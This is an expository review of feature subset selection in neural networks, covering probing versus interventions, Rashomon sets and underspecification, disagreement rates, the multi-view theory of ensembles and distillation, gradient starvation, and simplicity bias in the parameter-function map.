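# Feature subset selection in neural networks and the diversity of the functions they learn

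## What it means for a network to select features

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one as a classifier, an engineer sets the weights to small random values, runs labelled examples through the network, and uses an algorithm (usually a form of gradient descent) to repeatedly adjust the weights so that the outputs come closer to the labels. There is nearly always more than one way to label the examples correctly. Most photographs of a car show wheels, headlights and windows, and any of these would be enough to identify it. Feature subset selection occurs when training makes the network depend on some of these features and not on others.

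The features a network selects are determined during training, not specified in advance. They depend on the data, the network's architecture and chance details of the training run, such as the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. A second run on the same data could therefore select different features, and the second network might or might not answer some inputs differently from the first. This matters to people who study the internal workings of trained networks, because a finding about one network carries over to another only if training tends to select the same features.

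### Available, represented and used features

A feature here is a property of the input that can help predict the label. A useful feature can be absent from some examples and misleading in others. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) illustrate this with cars in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*. A car facing the camera may show no wheels, and its headlights may look like a cat's eyes.

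Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" sometimes for a property of the input and sometimes for a component inside the network, such as a neuron. They borrow philosophy's distinction between the content of a representation (here, the property) and its vehicle (the component). The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the second sense, defining a feature as a geometric structure, such as a direction, in the space of the network's activations (the values of its internal units for a given input). Below, "feature" means the content, such as wheels, rather than whatever inside the network responds to them.

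The wheels are *available* if the training photographs contain them and their presence correlates with the label. They are *represented* if an observer could tell from the activations alone whether a photograph contains wheels. They are *used* if changing only the wheels changes the network's output. A network can represent the wheels very well without using them. The feature subset of a trained network is the set of available features that it uses.

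To find out whether a network represents a property, researchers usually freeze the network and train a linear decoder, or probe, to predict the property from the network's activations. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, did this with artificial images in which they controlled shape, texture and colour separately. Even before training, when the weights were random, a decoder could predict colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of one standard image network, where chance accuracy was one in seven. After they trained networks to classify by one property, decoders recovered the other two less accurately, but still above chance. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports a similar result for language. It describes networks trained on versions of a reasoning task that never required a certain linguistic property, from which decoders still recovered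 that property with up to about 80% accuracy. A successful decoder is therefore poor evidence that training selected the property.

Testing whether a network uses a feature requires an intervention. The simplest kind alters the input, for example by painting out the wheels. Another kind alters the activations. In activation patching, an experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with decoding in an image network they had trained to count black shapes. In the last layers, a decoder could read the total count from the image patches that contained a shape with more than 90% accuracy, yet patching those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, decoders recovered the count badly, but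 copying the activations of a single shape from an image with two shapes into an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. The network certainly used the count somewhere, so the mismatch concerns where the network used it more than which features it selected. Still, decoding a feature at a given place in the network cannot show whether the network uses it there.

A similar gap between what a probe can decode and what the network uses appears in a language model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split its direction into components with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Removing components that ranked high both for the probe and for the model's own sensitivity flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false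 answers. Removing the same number of components that ranked high for the probe alone flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. In repeats over five seeds, the contrast shrank to 10.5% against 5.9%, so the probe-only components did have some effect. The method used to fit the decoder also matters. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) attributes part of the problem to ordinary least squares, which can find a direction that predicts a variable well but has little effect when an experimenter shifts activations along it, and recommends tuning the fit by the effect of interventions.

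Interventions also have limits. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a probe supports the claim that something can be decoded from a layer, and an intervention supports the claim that changing the layer changes behaviour under the conditions tested. Neither is enough to identify *the* mechanism. Redundant features can mislead an experimenter. Suppose a network answers "car" whenever the picture has wheels or windows. If a picture has both, painting out either one leaves the answer unchanged, and only removing both has an effect. An experimenter who removed one feature at a time and recorded only the label would wrongly conclude that the network uses neither. Removing features in combination, or recording the network's numerical score instead of its label, avoids some of these errors.

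### Selecting from a list and making the list

Some authors would object to the phrase "feature selection" for any of this. Allen-Zhu and Li keep it for models whose features are fixed before training. Their main case is an approximation of a neural network that holds when the weights W stay close to their initial values W₀:

f(W, x) ≈ f(W₀, x) + (W − W₀) · ∇f(W₀, x)

Here ∇f(W₀, x), the gradient with respect to the weights, is a long list of numbers computed from the input x. The random initial weights determine how x is turned into this list, and training can only change how much each entry counts. Allen-Zhu and Li use "feature learning" for the case where the list itself changes during training, and they argue that real deep networks do this. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) reviews a precise version of the same idea. The inner product of the gradients for two inputs x and x′ measures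 how similarly the network treats them, and feature learning occurs if this measure changes during training. Hermann and Lampinen write of feature selection in ordinary image networks without making this distinction. Below, "feature selection" covers both cases.

In a model with a fixed list of input features, a researcher can look up which ones have nonzero weights. A deep network has no such list, so the researcher has to guess at candidate features and then test them.

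### Many good models

The problem was first described for linear regression, a simpler model that predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of variables. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) imagined an analyst who wants the best five variables out of 30. There are about 140,000 ways to choose them. Analysts usually take the set with the smallest error, but Breiman wrote that many others generally come within 1% of it. He gave three such equations as an illustration. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, so they give almost entirely different accounts of which variables matter.

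Breiman called this the Rashomon Effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell different stories about them. He also saw it in decision trees, where removing a random 2–3% of the training data could give a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He mentions in passing that he trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, starting from new random weights each time, and found 32 distinct minima with about equal test error, each giving "a different picture".

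A sizeable literature has grown from these few paragraphs. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, found 80 papers centred on the subject. They give the modern definition of a Rashomon set, in which two models belong to the same set if they differ by no more than a chosen threshold on every performance measure the developer cares about. For accuracy alone and a threshold ε, the condition is |accuracy(h₁) − accuracy(h₂)| ≤ ε. Breiman saw the effect above all as an argument about knowledge. As Rudin (2025) restates it in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, if many different models are equally good, an analyst cannot tell from the fit which of them produced the data.

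D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They compare this to a system with too few equations. If we know only that x + y = 10, then (3, 7) and (6, 4) are both correct, and nothing in the problem favours either. Their informal wording counts different weights as different solutions, but a narrower sense is more useful here, in which a problem is underspecified if many different *functions* fit the training and test data equally well.

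D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from the more familiar problem of shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in training but fail elsewhere. For example, an earlier study found that a skin-cancer classifier relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors use to mark suspicious lesions. Because ink predicts the label in training, perhaps better than anything else in the image, one would expect every well-trained network to use it and two runs to share the fault. With underspecification, two runs that differ only in the seed score the same on the ordinary test but go wrong in different ways on data of another kind.

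The method in *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) estimates how underspecified a problem is, meaning how far its solution is from unique. It trains as many models as it can under a constraint that keeps them different from each other, and uses the number of models as the measure.

### Two cues that always match

A small example shows the difference between features and functions. Suppose each input consists of two binary cues, A and B, that match in every training example, and the label equals their shared value. Training then covers two of the four possible inputs. A rule that gets those two right can give either label on each of the other two, so four rules fit the training data.

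| A | B | In training? | "Answer A" | "Answer B" | "1 if both" | "1 if either" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All four fit the training data perfectly and would also perfectly fit a test set from the same source. Suppose that the cues conflict in 4% of later cases. "Answer A" and "answer B" then disagree on that 4%. If the true label matches A in half of the conflicts, each rule is right 98% of the time, so accuracy doesn't reveal the difference between them. If the true label always matches A, the rules still disagree on 4% of cases, but their accuracies are 100% and 96%.

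Different functions can use the same feature subset. In the last two columns, "1 if both" and "1 if either" use the same two cues, since changing either cue can change the output, but they also disagree on the whole 4%.

Different subsets can also produce the same function. Suppose A is "the polygon has three sides" and B is "the polygon has three corners". A and B can never conflict, so no input matches the last two rows of the table, and all four rules are the same function. Because no change to the input could alter one cue without the other, it is debatable whether they are two features at all.

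Most real cases lie between the polygon example and the 4% example. A toy or a wreck could have wheels without windows, or windows without wheels, but the data at hand may include no such object. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, distinguish "predictive multiplicity", where equally accurate models give different predictions, from "procedural multiplicity", where they reach predictions in different ways. They cite two credit-scoring models that make the same prediction for every applicant in the data, one explained by gender and the other by income and tax payments. They note that models with different decision rules must differ on some conceivable input, but nobody will observe the difference if the data contain no such input. Whether two networks compute "the same function" therefore depends on which inputs we consider.

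### Measuring disagreement

The disagreement rate of two networks is the share of inputs on which their answers differ:

d(f, g) = (number of inputs x with f(x) ≠ g(x)) / (number of inputs)

The disagreement rate has other names, the most common being "churn". A raw rate means little without a baseline, because the range of possible values depends on how accurate the networks are, as *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) points out in its survey of such measures. Two binary classifiers disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If each is wrong on 10% of inputs and their errors are independent, they disagree on 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of inputs. The rate is zero if they err on exactly the same inputs and 20% if they never err together.

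With two classes, the disagreement rate d equals the sum of the two classifiers' error rates minus twice the share of inputs that both get wrong, so we can calculate the shared errors from d and the error rates. If each classifier has an error rate of 10%, a measured d of 6% would mean that both fail on the same 7% of inputs, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) proposes a measure that corrects for chance in this way. It notes that when classifiers are accurate, their errors give most of the information about how similar they are, because two good classifiers will agree on the easy inputs however they work.

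Disagreement rates for pairs of classifiers can also understate the variation in a larger group. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) gives a small constructed example in which any two of the equally accurate classifiers differ on 50 points, but the predictions for 100 points depend on which classifier is used.

The rate at which two networks disagree is evidence about the functions they compute, but only indirect evidence about the features they use. Two networks that use the same features may weigh them slightly differently and so disagree on borderline cases. Networks that use different features may still rarely disagree on ordinary test data if the features are redundant, so that any one of them is enough for most examples. Determining whether two networks use the same features requires inputs on which the features conflict, or an intervention inside the networks.

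### Four meanings of a canonical solution

A canonical solution to a task would be one that every successful training run reaches. People who discuss whether one exists can mean quite different things by the term.

They may mean that every run learns the same function. In practice, this means that the disagreement rate between runs is near zero on a stated range of inputs, so the claim can be true for photographs like those in training but false for drawings.

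They may mean that every run uses the same features. The table above shows that runs can use the same features without computing the same function on the data, and vice versa.

The claim may concern the algorithm, the sequence of intermediate steps from input to output. One network could identify triangles by counting sides and another by counting corners, and both would give the same output for every input. Williams and colleagues note that this possibility is a common reason for looking inside networks, because many algorithms can usually perform the same task, and success at the task does not reveal which one a network runs.

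The claim may also be that networks have the same weights, up to a relabelling of the neurons. Relabelling has to be allowed because swapping two neurons in the same layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the position of every weight involved but leaves the function the same. A layer of 100 neurons has 100! such orderings, more than 10¹⁵⁷. Networks with the same weights in this sense also share their algorithm, features and function, so this is the most demanding of the four claims, and we can infer little about the other three when it fails. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) notes that networks trained from nearly identical starting weights can end with different parameters and still represent the same function, because of symmetries such as neuron swaps.

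Breiman, for example, reported that the networks at his 32 minima had about equal test errors, but he did not say how often they disagreed on individual inputs. They could therefore have learned 32 different functions or far fewer.

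## Theory: a random choice between equally good features

Breiman could have averaged his networks' outputs to check whether they had learned different functions. If several networks produce the same outputs, their average is no better than any one of them, so a gain in accuracy from averaging shows that the networks differ. Allen-Zhu and Li averaged the outputs of ten ResNet-34 networks, a standard image classifier, to form an ensemble. This raised accuracy by about five percentage points on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ten networks were trained on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds. Each fitted the training data perfectly, and their test accuracies differed by only a few tenths of a point.

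Their explanation is that each network learns only some of the features that would identify a class, depending on its random seed, and that averaging the networks' outputs combines nearly all of them. They call data "multi-view" if each class has several features that are each enough to identify it, and they proved that the explanation holds for a simplified network trained on artificial data of this kind.

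### Two classes and four features

Suppose the classes are cars and cats. Wheels or windows identify a car, and eyes or ears identify a cat. Both car features appear at full strength in 80% of the car pictures, only the wheels in 10%, and only the windows in 10%. Each car picture also contains one of the cat features at strength 0.1, as when headlights look a little like a cat's eyes. The cat pictures follow the same pattern with the roles reversed.

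An engineer trains the network by gradient descent on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. At first p is about one half for every picture, so they all contribute. The network soon comes to respond strongly to one feature of each class, say wheels and eyes. For the 90% of cars with visible wheels, p is now close to 1, so these pictures contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

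The other 10% are cars that show only their windows. Windows appear in 90% of all cars, but most of those cars have wheels too and no longer contribute any gradient. The network has too few examples left to learn about windows from, so it fits them by memorising the noise in each picture. Training accuracy reaches 100%, but test accuracy is 90% because new cars that show only their windows have different noise and the network gets them wrong.

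A network that chose windows would also score 90%, but it would fail on the cars that show only wheels. Two networks that choose the same car feature agree on all the cars, while two that choose different features disagree on the 20% of cars that show only one feature. Each case has probability one half, so the average disagreement rate is 10%. This is less than the 18% that independent errors would give, because half the time both networks fail on the same cars.

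### How the initial weights decide

Each neuron in Allen-Zhu and Li's network has a weight vector w, and its response to a piece of the input depends on the inner product of w and that piece. For each feature v, Λ is the largest inner product between v and the weight vector of any neuron for v's class. Before training, Λ is small and random, so it is slightly larger for one of the two car features than for the other.

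Training magnifies this difference because of the shape of the neuron's response. For small inner products z, the response in their network is proportional to z⁴, so its slope is proportional to z³. Leaving out constants and noise, a feature's Λ grows as

dΛ/dt = S · Λ³

where S measures how often and how strongly the feature appears in the training pictures of its class. If S = 1 for both features, the solution is

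Λ(t) = Λ₀ / √(1 − 2Λ₀²t)

Suppose wheels start at 1.1 (in some very small unit) and windows at 1.0. The formula for wheels becomes infinite at t ≈ 0.41, when windows have only reached 2.4, still very small. In real training, wheels stop growing once the network has fitted the pictures that contain them. By then almost nothing is left to make windows grow, so the initial 10% lead determines which feature the network learns.

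The proof uses a more general form of this condition. With a response proportional to z^q for small z, feature 1 beats feature 2 if, up to a small safety margin,

Λ₁(0) > Λ₂(0) · (S₂/S₁)^(1/(q−2))

With q = 4, a feature whose S is twice as large as another's wins if its initial Λ is more than 71% of the other's. The weaker feature can therefore still win, but less often.

An earlier version of this race appears in *Feature Purification* (2020), a theoretical study of networks trained to resist adversarial inputs. It showed that random Gaussian initialization always produces some "lucky neurons" whose weights correlate slightly more than usual with one feature, and called their growth "lottery ticket winning". Allen-Zhu and Li also show that neurons that start well behind never learn anything useful for their class.

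### The theorem

The general version has k classes with two features each, represented by 2k vectors at right angles to one another. An input consists of k² patches. A few patches contain the features, and the rest contain noise and faint traces of other features. A share μ of the inputs are "single-view", which means that one of the two features of their class is almost absent. The network has two layers. For large enough k, the following holds with high probability:

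| What is trained | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| A single network | 0 | between 0.49μ and 0.51μ |
| An ensemble of several such networks | 0 | at most 0.01μ |
| A network distilled from the ensemble | 0 | at most 0.01μ |
| A network distilled from another single network | 0 | at most 0.26μ |

In the example with cars and cats, μ is 20%, so μ/2 gives the 10% error found above. The first row also explains why accuracy hardly varies between seeds. Training selects a feature at random for each of the k classes separately, and whichever features it selects, the network fails on about half of the single-view inputs. There are about 2^k possible feature subsets, all with nearly the same test accuracy. On this theory, networks trained on labels have no canonical feature subset and no canonical function.

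### What averaging recovers

If a network misses a given feature with probability one half, then L independent networks all miss it with probability (1/2)^L. This probability is 1 in 128 for seven networks, just under the theorem's 0.01, and 1 in 1,024 for ten. With 100 classes there are 200 features, and ten networks together would miss an average of 0.2 features.

But one network with the feature may not be enough, because averaging dilutes it. Suppose an image of a car shows only its windows, at strength 1, and a trace of cat's eyes, at strength 0.1, and each network's score for a class is the strength of the feature it recognises. If one network in ten has learned windows, the average score for "car" is 0.1. If five of the ten have learned eyes, the average score for "cat" is 5 × 0.1 / 10 = 0.05, so the ensemble correctly chooses "car". With a trace of 0.3, the score for "cat" would be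 0.15, and the ensemble would need two networks that have learned windows. The chance that fewer than two of the ten have done so is 11 in 1,024, eleven times the chance that none has.

More networks are also needed when the features differ in strength, because networks learn the weaker one less often. The theorem covers this case, but its ensemble result requires fairly narrow networks, because the proof's guarantee for the weaker feature shrinks as the number of neurons grows. Under these conditions, the required number of networks grows only as a power of log k.

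### How distillation transfers features

A single network is large enough to learn all the features, but one trained on labels stops before it has done so. In distillation, an engineer trains a new network, the student, to match the ensemble's output probabilities on the same training pictures, in place of or in addition to the labels. This pushes the student to learn features beyond those it needs to fit the labels.

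A picture of a car may show wheels, windows and a faint trace of cat's eyes. The members of the ensemble have between them learned all four features (wheels, windows, eyes and ears), so the ensemble's scores for "car" and "cat" on such a picture are in the ratio 2 to 0.1. A student that recognises cats only by their ears gives "cat" a score of 0. The student already labels the picture correctly, so training on labels would hardly change it further. To match the ensemble, it has to raise its score for "cat" on the many car pictures that contain a trace of eyes, but not on the others. It can do this by learning from the car pictures to respond to cats' eyes. Researchers call the information in these small probabilities "dark knowledge".

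In the theorem, the student learns every feature. Two students with different seeds would therefore use the same feature subset, and distillation would produce the canonical solution that training on labels does not reach.

The last row of the table covers self-distillation, in which the teacher is a single network of the same design. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that the student learns both the features its own initial weights favour and those the teacher learned. When the two features of each class are about equally strong, the teacher's own feature differs from the student's in half the classes. Together they cover about three quarters of all features, and the error falls from μ/2 to about μ/4.

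### Why a kernel model has no lottery

None of this happens in a kernel model, the fixed-list approximation from the first section. A kernel model is linear in its trained weights, so with a standard loss and a penalty on the squared size of those weights, the training objective has a single minimum. Gradient descent reaches it from any starting point and with any order of the data, so every run on the same list gives the same function, and averaging the runs changes nothing.

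The seed can still matter because, in a network of finite width, the list of features depends on the random initial weights. An ensemble of kernel models with different seeds can therefore use more features than a single model. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this on CIFAR-100 with the kernel version of a small residual network. The best of ten single models scored 31.9% and the ensemble 38.3%, but a joint model trained on all ten lists scored 41.5%. A model distilled from the ensemble scored only 31.4%, as would be expected if its own list lacks the features that the ensemble used.

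In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied regression on random features, with more features than training examples. They proved that without a penalty, the average of infinitely many such models equals one infinitely wide model at every input, and that with a small penalty this holds approximately. Each finite model is then a noisy approximation of the infinitely wide one, and the disagreement between seeds measures how far a model of that width falls short of it. Dern and colleagues also take their result to support earlier experiments in which ensembles of real neural networks had little advantage over a single larger network. If that is right in general, a random choice between features is not needed to explain why ensembles work.

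### Tests on photographs

To test the theory on real networks, Allen-Zhu and Li trained several designs on CIFAR-100. These are their results for ResNet-28-2, a residual network with 28 layers and double the usual width:

| What was trained | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| A single network (mean of ten) | 76.4% |
| An ensemble of ten | 81.1% |
| The sum of ten networks, trained jointly | 73.2% |
| A network distilled from the ensemble | 79.0% |
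| A network distilled from another single network | 78.1% |
| An ensemble of ten distilled networks | 80.4% |

The jointly trained sum has as many weights as the ensemble, so the ensemble's advantage cannot come from size alone. According to the multi-view theory, the sum is one large network that stops learning features once it has fitted most of the examples. This would explain why it gains nothing, but it hardly explains why it does three points worse than a single small network. With the much wider ResNet-28-10, the sum of four networks did about as well as one. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) offers a rival explanation, in which joint training makes the members appear diverse when they are not, and the ensemble then generalises badly. The failure of joint training is therefore weak evidence for the multi-view theory in particular.

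The distillation results are in the direction the theorem predicts, but the effect is smaller. The student recovers a little over half of the ensemble's gain, while the theorem predicts nearly all of it. The ten distilled networks averaged 78.9%, so combining them added about 1.4 points, compared with 4.7 for the original networks. Distillation evidently removed most, but not all, of the useful variety between seeds.

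These accuracies do not show which features the networks learned. Allen-Zhu and Li give some evidence of that with heat maps of a few car pictures, in which ten networks respond to different parts of the car. They also tested for redundancy inside a network. They froze the lower layers of a trained ResNet-28-2 and used their output, 64 channels that each record a different pattern across the image, as the input to new upper layers. They trained eight sets of upper layers, each on a different eighth of the channels. Single-model accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.2%, but the accuracy of the ensemble of eight fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. They call this strong evidence that there are multiple views even in the middle of a network.

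This result is good evidence of redundancy, but it is barely relevant to the lottery, because the experimenters gave each network different channels. In another version of the experiment, they averaged the channels in groups of eight, so that all eight networks received the same reduced input and differed only in their seeds. Single-network accuracy was almost the same as before, at 68.9%, but the ensemble reached only 72.9%. Most of the recovery in the first version thus seems to come from the ensemble's access to all 64 channels.

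### A control without redundant features

If ensembles help by collecting redundant features, they should not help on data without such features. Allen-Zhu and Li drew inputs from Gaussian distributions and used a small hidden network to sort them into ten classes. They created versions of the data by varying the kind of hidden network, the label noise and the gap between classes. On each version, they trained ten networks of each of several designs. In their summary of the best results, the ensemble never beat the single network by more than one point and often did slightly worse.

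The comparison is a little unfair to the ensembles, because the baseline here was the best of ten networks, whereas on CIFAR-100 it was the mean of ten. The best of ten is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly one point in these experiments, so this choice could hide a small benefit but not one of nearly five points. The control therefore counts against the common view that an ensemble helps merely by averaging out random variation between runs, since accuracy varied more between these runs than between those on CIFAR-100. It supports the multi-view theory itself less strongly, because Gaussian noise differs from photographs in many ways besides lacking redundant features.

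### The assumptions, and later evidence

Some of the theorem's assumptions are easy to relax. The features need not be exactly at right angles, and one feature of a class may be consistently stronger than the other. The proof requires many classes, but Allen-Zhu and Li state that it can be adapted to two classes if each has more features, in which case a network learns several features per class but misses others.

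The assumption about the shape of the neuron's response is a more serious limitation. The winner-take-all race depends on a response that starts off very flat, and the proof requires q to be at least 3. At q = 2 the equation above becomes dΛ/dt = S · Λ, so two equally strong features keep the same ratio throughout, and a 10% lead stays at 10%. The rectified linear unit, the standard response in practical networks, has no such flat start. A deep network might still produce a similar race because the signal passes through many layers, but the theorem covers only two-layer networks.

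Width may matter more than the theorem implies. In the theorem, both wide and narrow networks miss one feature per class, and an ensemble of narrow networks learns all the features. But *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?* (2024) reports that wide networks learn some features that several narrow networks joined together do not capture. If so, an ensemble of small networks would not always learn all the features in the data.

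Much of the later theory starts from this kind of artificial data. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) lists studies that use it to analyse optimisers, data augmentation and network architectures, and uses it to study how a weak model can train a stronger one. These studies show that the framework is productive, but they assume the structure of the data and do not test whether photographs or text have it.

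In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained language models repeatedly on a fixed set of 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) and measured the loss on unseen text, where lower is better. They extrapolated that the loss would approach 3.43 as a single model grew, and 3.34 as more models with 300 million parameters were added to an ensemble. An ensemble of three already beat the extrapolated limit for single models. At least when data are scarce, this goes against the suggestion of Dern and colleagues that a large enough single network does as well as an ensemble. Kim and colleagues also distilled an ensemble of eight into one model the size of a single member, which kept 83% of the improvement.

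They explain the advantage of ensembles with the multi-view theory, though they did not examine which features their models used. Their experiments also differ somewhat from the setting of Allen-Zhu and Li's proof. The student trained on a mixture of the original text and new text generated by the ensemble, whereas in the proof it learns from the ensemble's probabilities on the original data. The models in an ensemble differed in both initial weights and data order, and varying either one alone gave most of the benefit. In the proof, every training step uses the whole data set, so the initial weights are the only source of randomness. If language models do choose randomly between features, the order of the data can apparently determine the choice too.

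In *What Do Students Learn?*, Kang and Kim (2026) compared twenty small networks trained on CIFAR-100 labels, twenty students of the same design distilled from a larger network, and twenty of the larger teachers. From each network they took the 50 main directions of variation in the activations of the second-to-last layer, and they counted directions that correlated across networks as one "feature". The students shared 170 features with the teachers, while the networks trained on labels shared 96, so distillation made the students' features more like the teacher's. But the students used about 60 features per image, compared with 71 for the networks trained on labels, whereas the multi-view theory predicts that a student should gain features, even from a single teacher.

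The counts of 60 and 71 conflict with the theory less than they seem to, because they include every feature that was active in at least one of the twenty networks. A single network could contribute no more than 50. The lower count could mean that each student has fewer features, or that the students resemble one another more. The second explanation would fit the small gain from combining distilled networks. Even so, the theory gives no reason for the pooled set to shrink, and the CIFAR-10 feature counts described in a later section also conflict with it. These "features" are also directions in the activations and may not correspond to properties such as wheels or windows.

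## Theory: a systematic choice between unequal features

The random choice in Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem depends on the features of a class being about equally strong, and in real data they often are not. The wheels of a car may appear in more photographs than its headlights, take up more of the picture, or be easier to compute from the pixels. If one feature has a clear advantage, most training runs may select it regardless of seed. The feature subset could then be canonical even though the network ignores much of the useful information in the data. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that would produce such a bias.

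### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for a side effect of the cross-entropy loss. Once one feature has made a network confident about an example, that example contributes almost no gradient for learning the others. The multi-view theory relies on the same effect, but there the initial weights determine which feature comes first, whereas here the data do.

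Logistic regression, in effect a network without hidden layers, provides a numerical example. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and every training example has two features with the same sign as y, a strong one, x₁ = 3y, and a weak one, x₂ = y. The model's score for the correct label is m = 3w₁ + w₂, and the probability it gives that label is p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). Both weights start at zero, and with a learning rate of 0.5, each step of gradient descent adds 1.5(1 − p) to w₁ and 0.5(1 − p) to w₂. The last two columns show the same training without the strong feature.

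| Step | Strong feature's part of m | Weak feature's part of m | 1 − p | Weak feature alone: m | Weak feature alone: 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.076 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 0.29 | 0.053 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 0.31 | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 3.02 | 0.34 | 0.034 | 0.83 | 0.30 |

The strong feature contributes nine times as much as the weak one, because its scale counts once in the gradient and again when the model multiplies the weight by the input. After a single step, 1 − p drops from 0.50 to 0.076, and the weak feature hardly grows after that. Longer training does not fix this. With a small penalty on the weights, 0.005(w₁² + w₂²), the weak feature's contribution settles at 3.36 if it is alone and at 0.52 if the strong feature is present.

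Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned this comparison into a definition. Let s be the strength of a feature and z* the trained model's response to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

so that making feature 1 stronger leaves the model responding less to feature 2. They proved that this happens for two features of unequal strength that overlap slightly in the training examples. The proof uses the kernel approximation, in which every run on the same list of features reaches the same function. Starvation can therefore make a model neglect a useful feature without making its runs differ at all.

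Pezeshki and colleagues also showed the effect in a two-layer network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two curved clouds of points. When no straight line could separate the clouds, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer, switching to another optimiser or changing the architecture did not bring back the curved boundary.

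A feature can also starve because it is rare. Tachet des Combes and colleagues considered a class in which every example has one feature and only a fraction λ also has a second. Both features are absent from the other class, so either is conclusive. Suppose training stops when the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. Under strong simplifying assumptions, they proved that for an input with only the rare feature

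log-odds ≤ λ · log((1 − δ)/δ)

If δ is 0.0001 and 10% of the examples have the rare feature, the right-hand side is 0.92, which corresponds to a probability of 72%. If only 1% of them have it, the limit is 52%, close to chance.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues trained a network on photographs in which they had brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats. They report that it scored 100% on new photographs altered in the same way but 43.2% on unaltered ones, where guessing would give 50%. They attribute this to how frequently each feature appears, since every picture has a brightness but not every picture shows whiskers. But brightness is also far easier to compute than whiskers, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of frequency and ease of computation.

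### Volume

Starvation results from gradient descent, but the volume argument would hold even if an engineer drew weights at random until a network fit the training data. Some functions correspond to many more settings of the weights than others, so random draws would produce them more often.

Suppose a single unit receives the two matching cues from the first section, A and B, and outputs 1 if w₁A + w₂B + b > 0. The values of w₁, w₂ and b are drawn at random between −1 and 1. Of the draws that fit the training data, the table gives the share that produce each rule, first with equal cues and then with 3A in place of A.

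| Rule | Equal cues | A three times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer A" | 29% | 63% |
| "Answer B" | 29% | 7% |
| "1 if either" | 29% | 27% |
| "1 if both" | 14% | 3% |

With the stronger cue, "answer A" is more than nine times as common as "answer B", although no gradient was involved.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons. There are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, ways to assign an output to every possible input, and the network can express almost all of them. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. The counts fitted a simple law in which the most common function has a probability of about 1% and the r-th most common has 1/r of that. All the common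 functions were simple, in the sense that a compression algorithm could shorten their list of outputs a great deal. This agrees with a general bound from information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

where K(f) approximates the length in bits of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants that do not depend on f. If a = 1, every 20 bits of extra description lower the bound by a factor of about a million.

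To apply this to training, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that stochastic gradient descent (SGD, gradient descent on small random batches of examples) is roughly equally likely to reach any of the weights that fit the data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption. For each of several small tasks, such as sorting handwritten digits or film reviews into two classes, they trained between ten thousand and a million networks. They treated the answers a network gave on a test set as its function and counted how often each function appeared. They then estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would give the same function, using an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. The two probabilities correlated closely. The choice of optimiser and the batch size had smaller but measurable effects.

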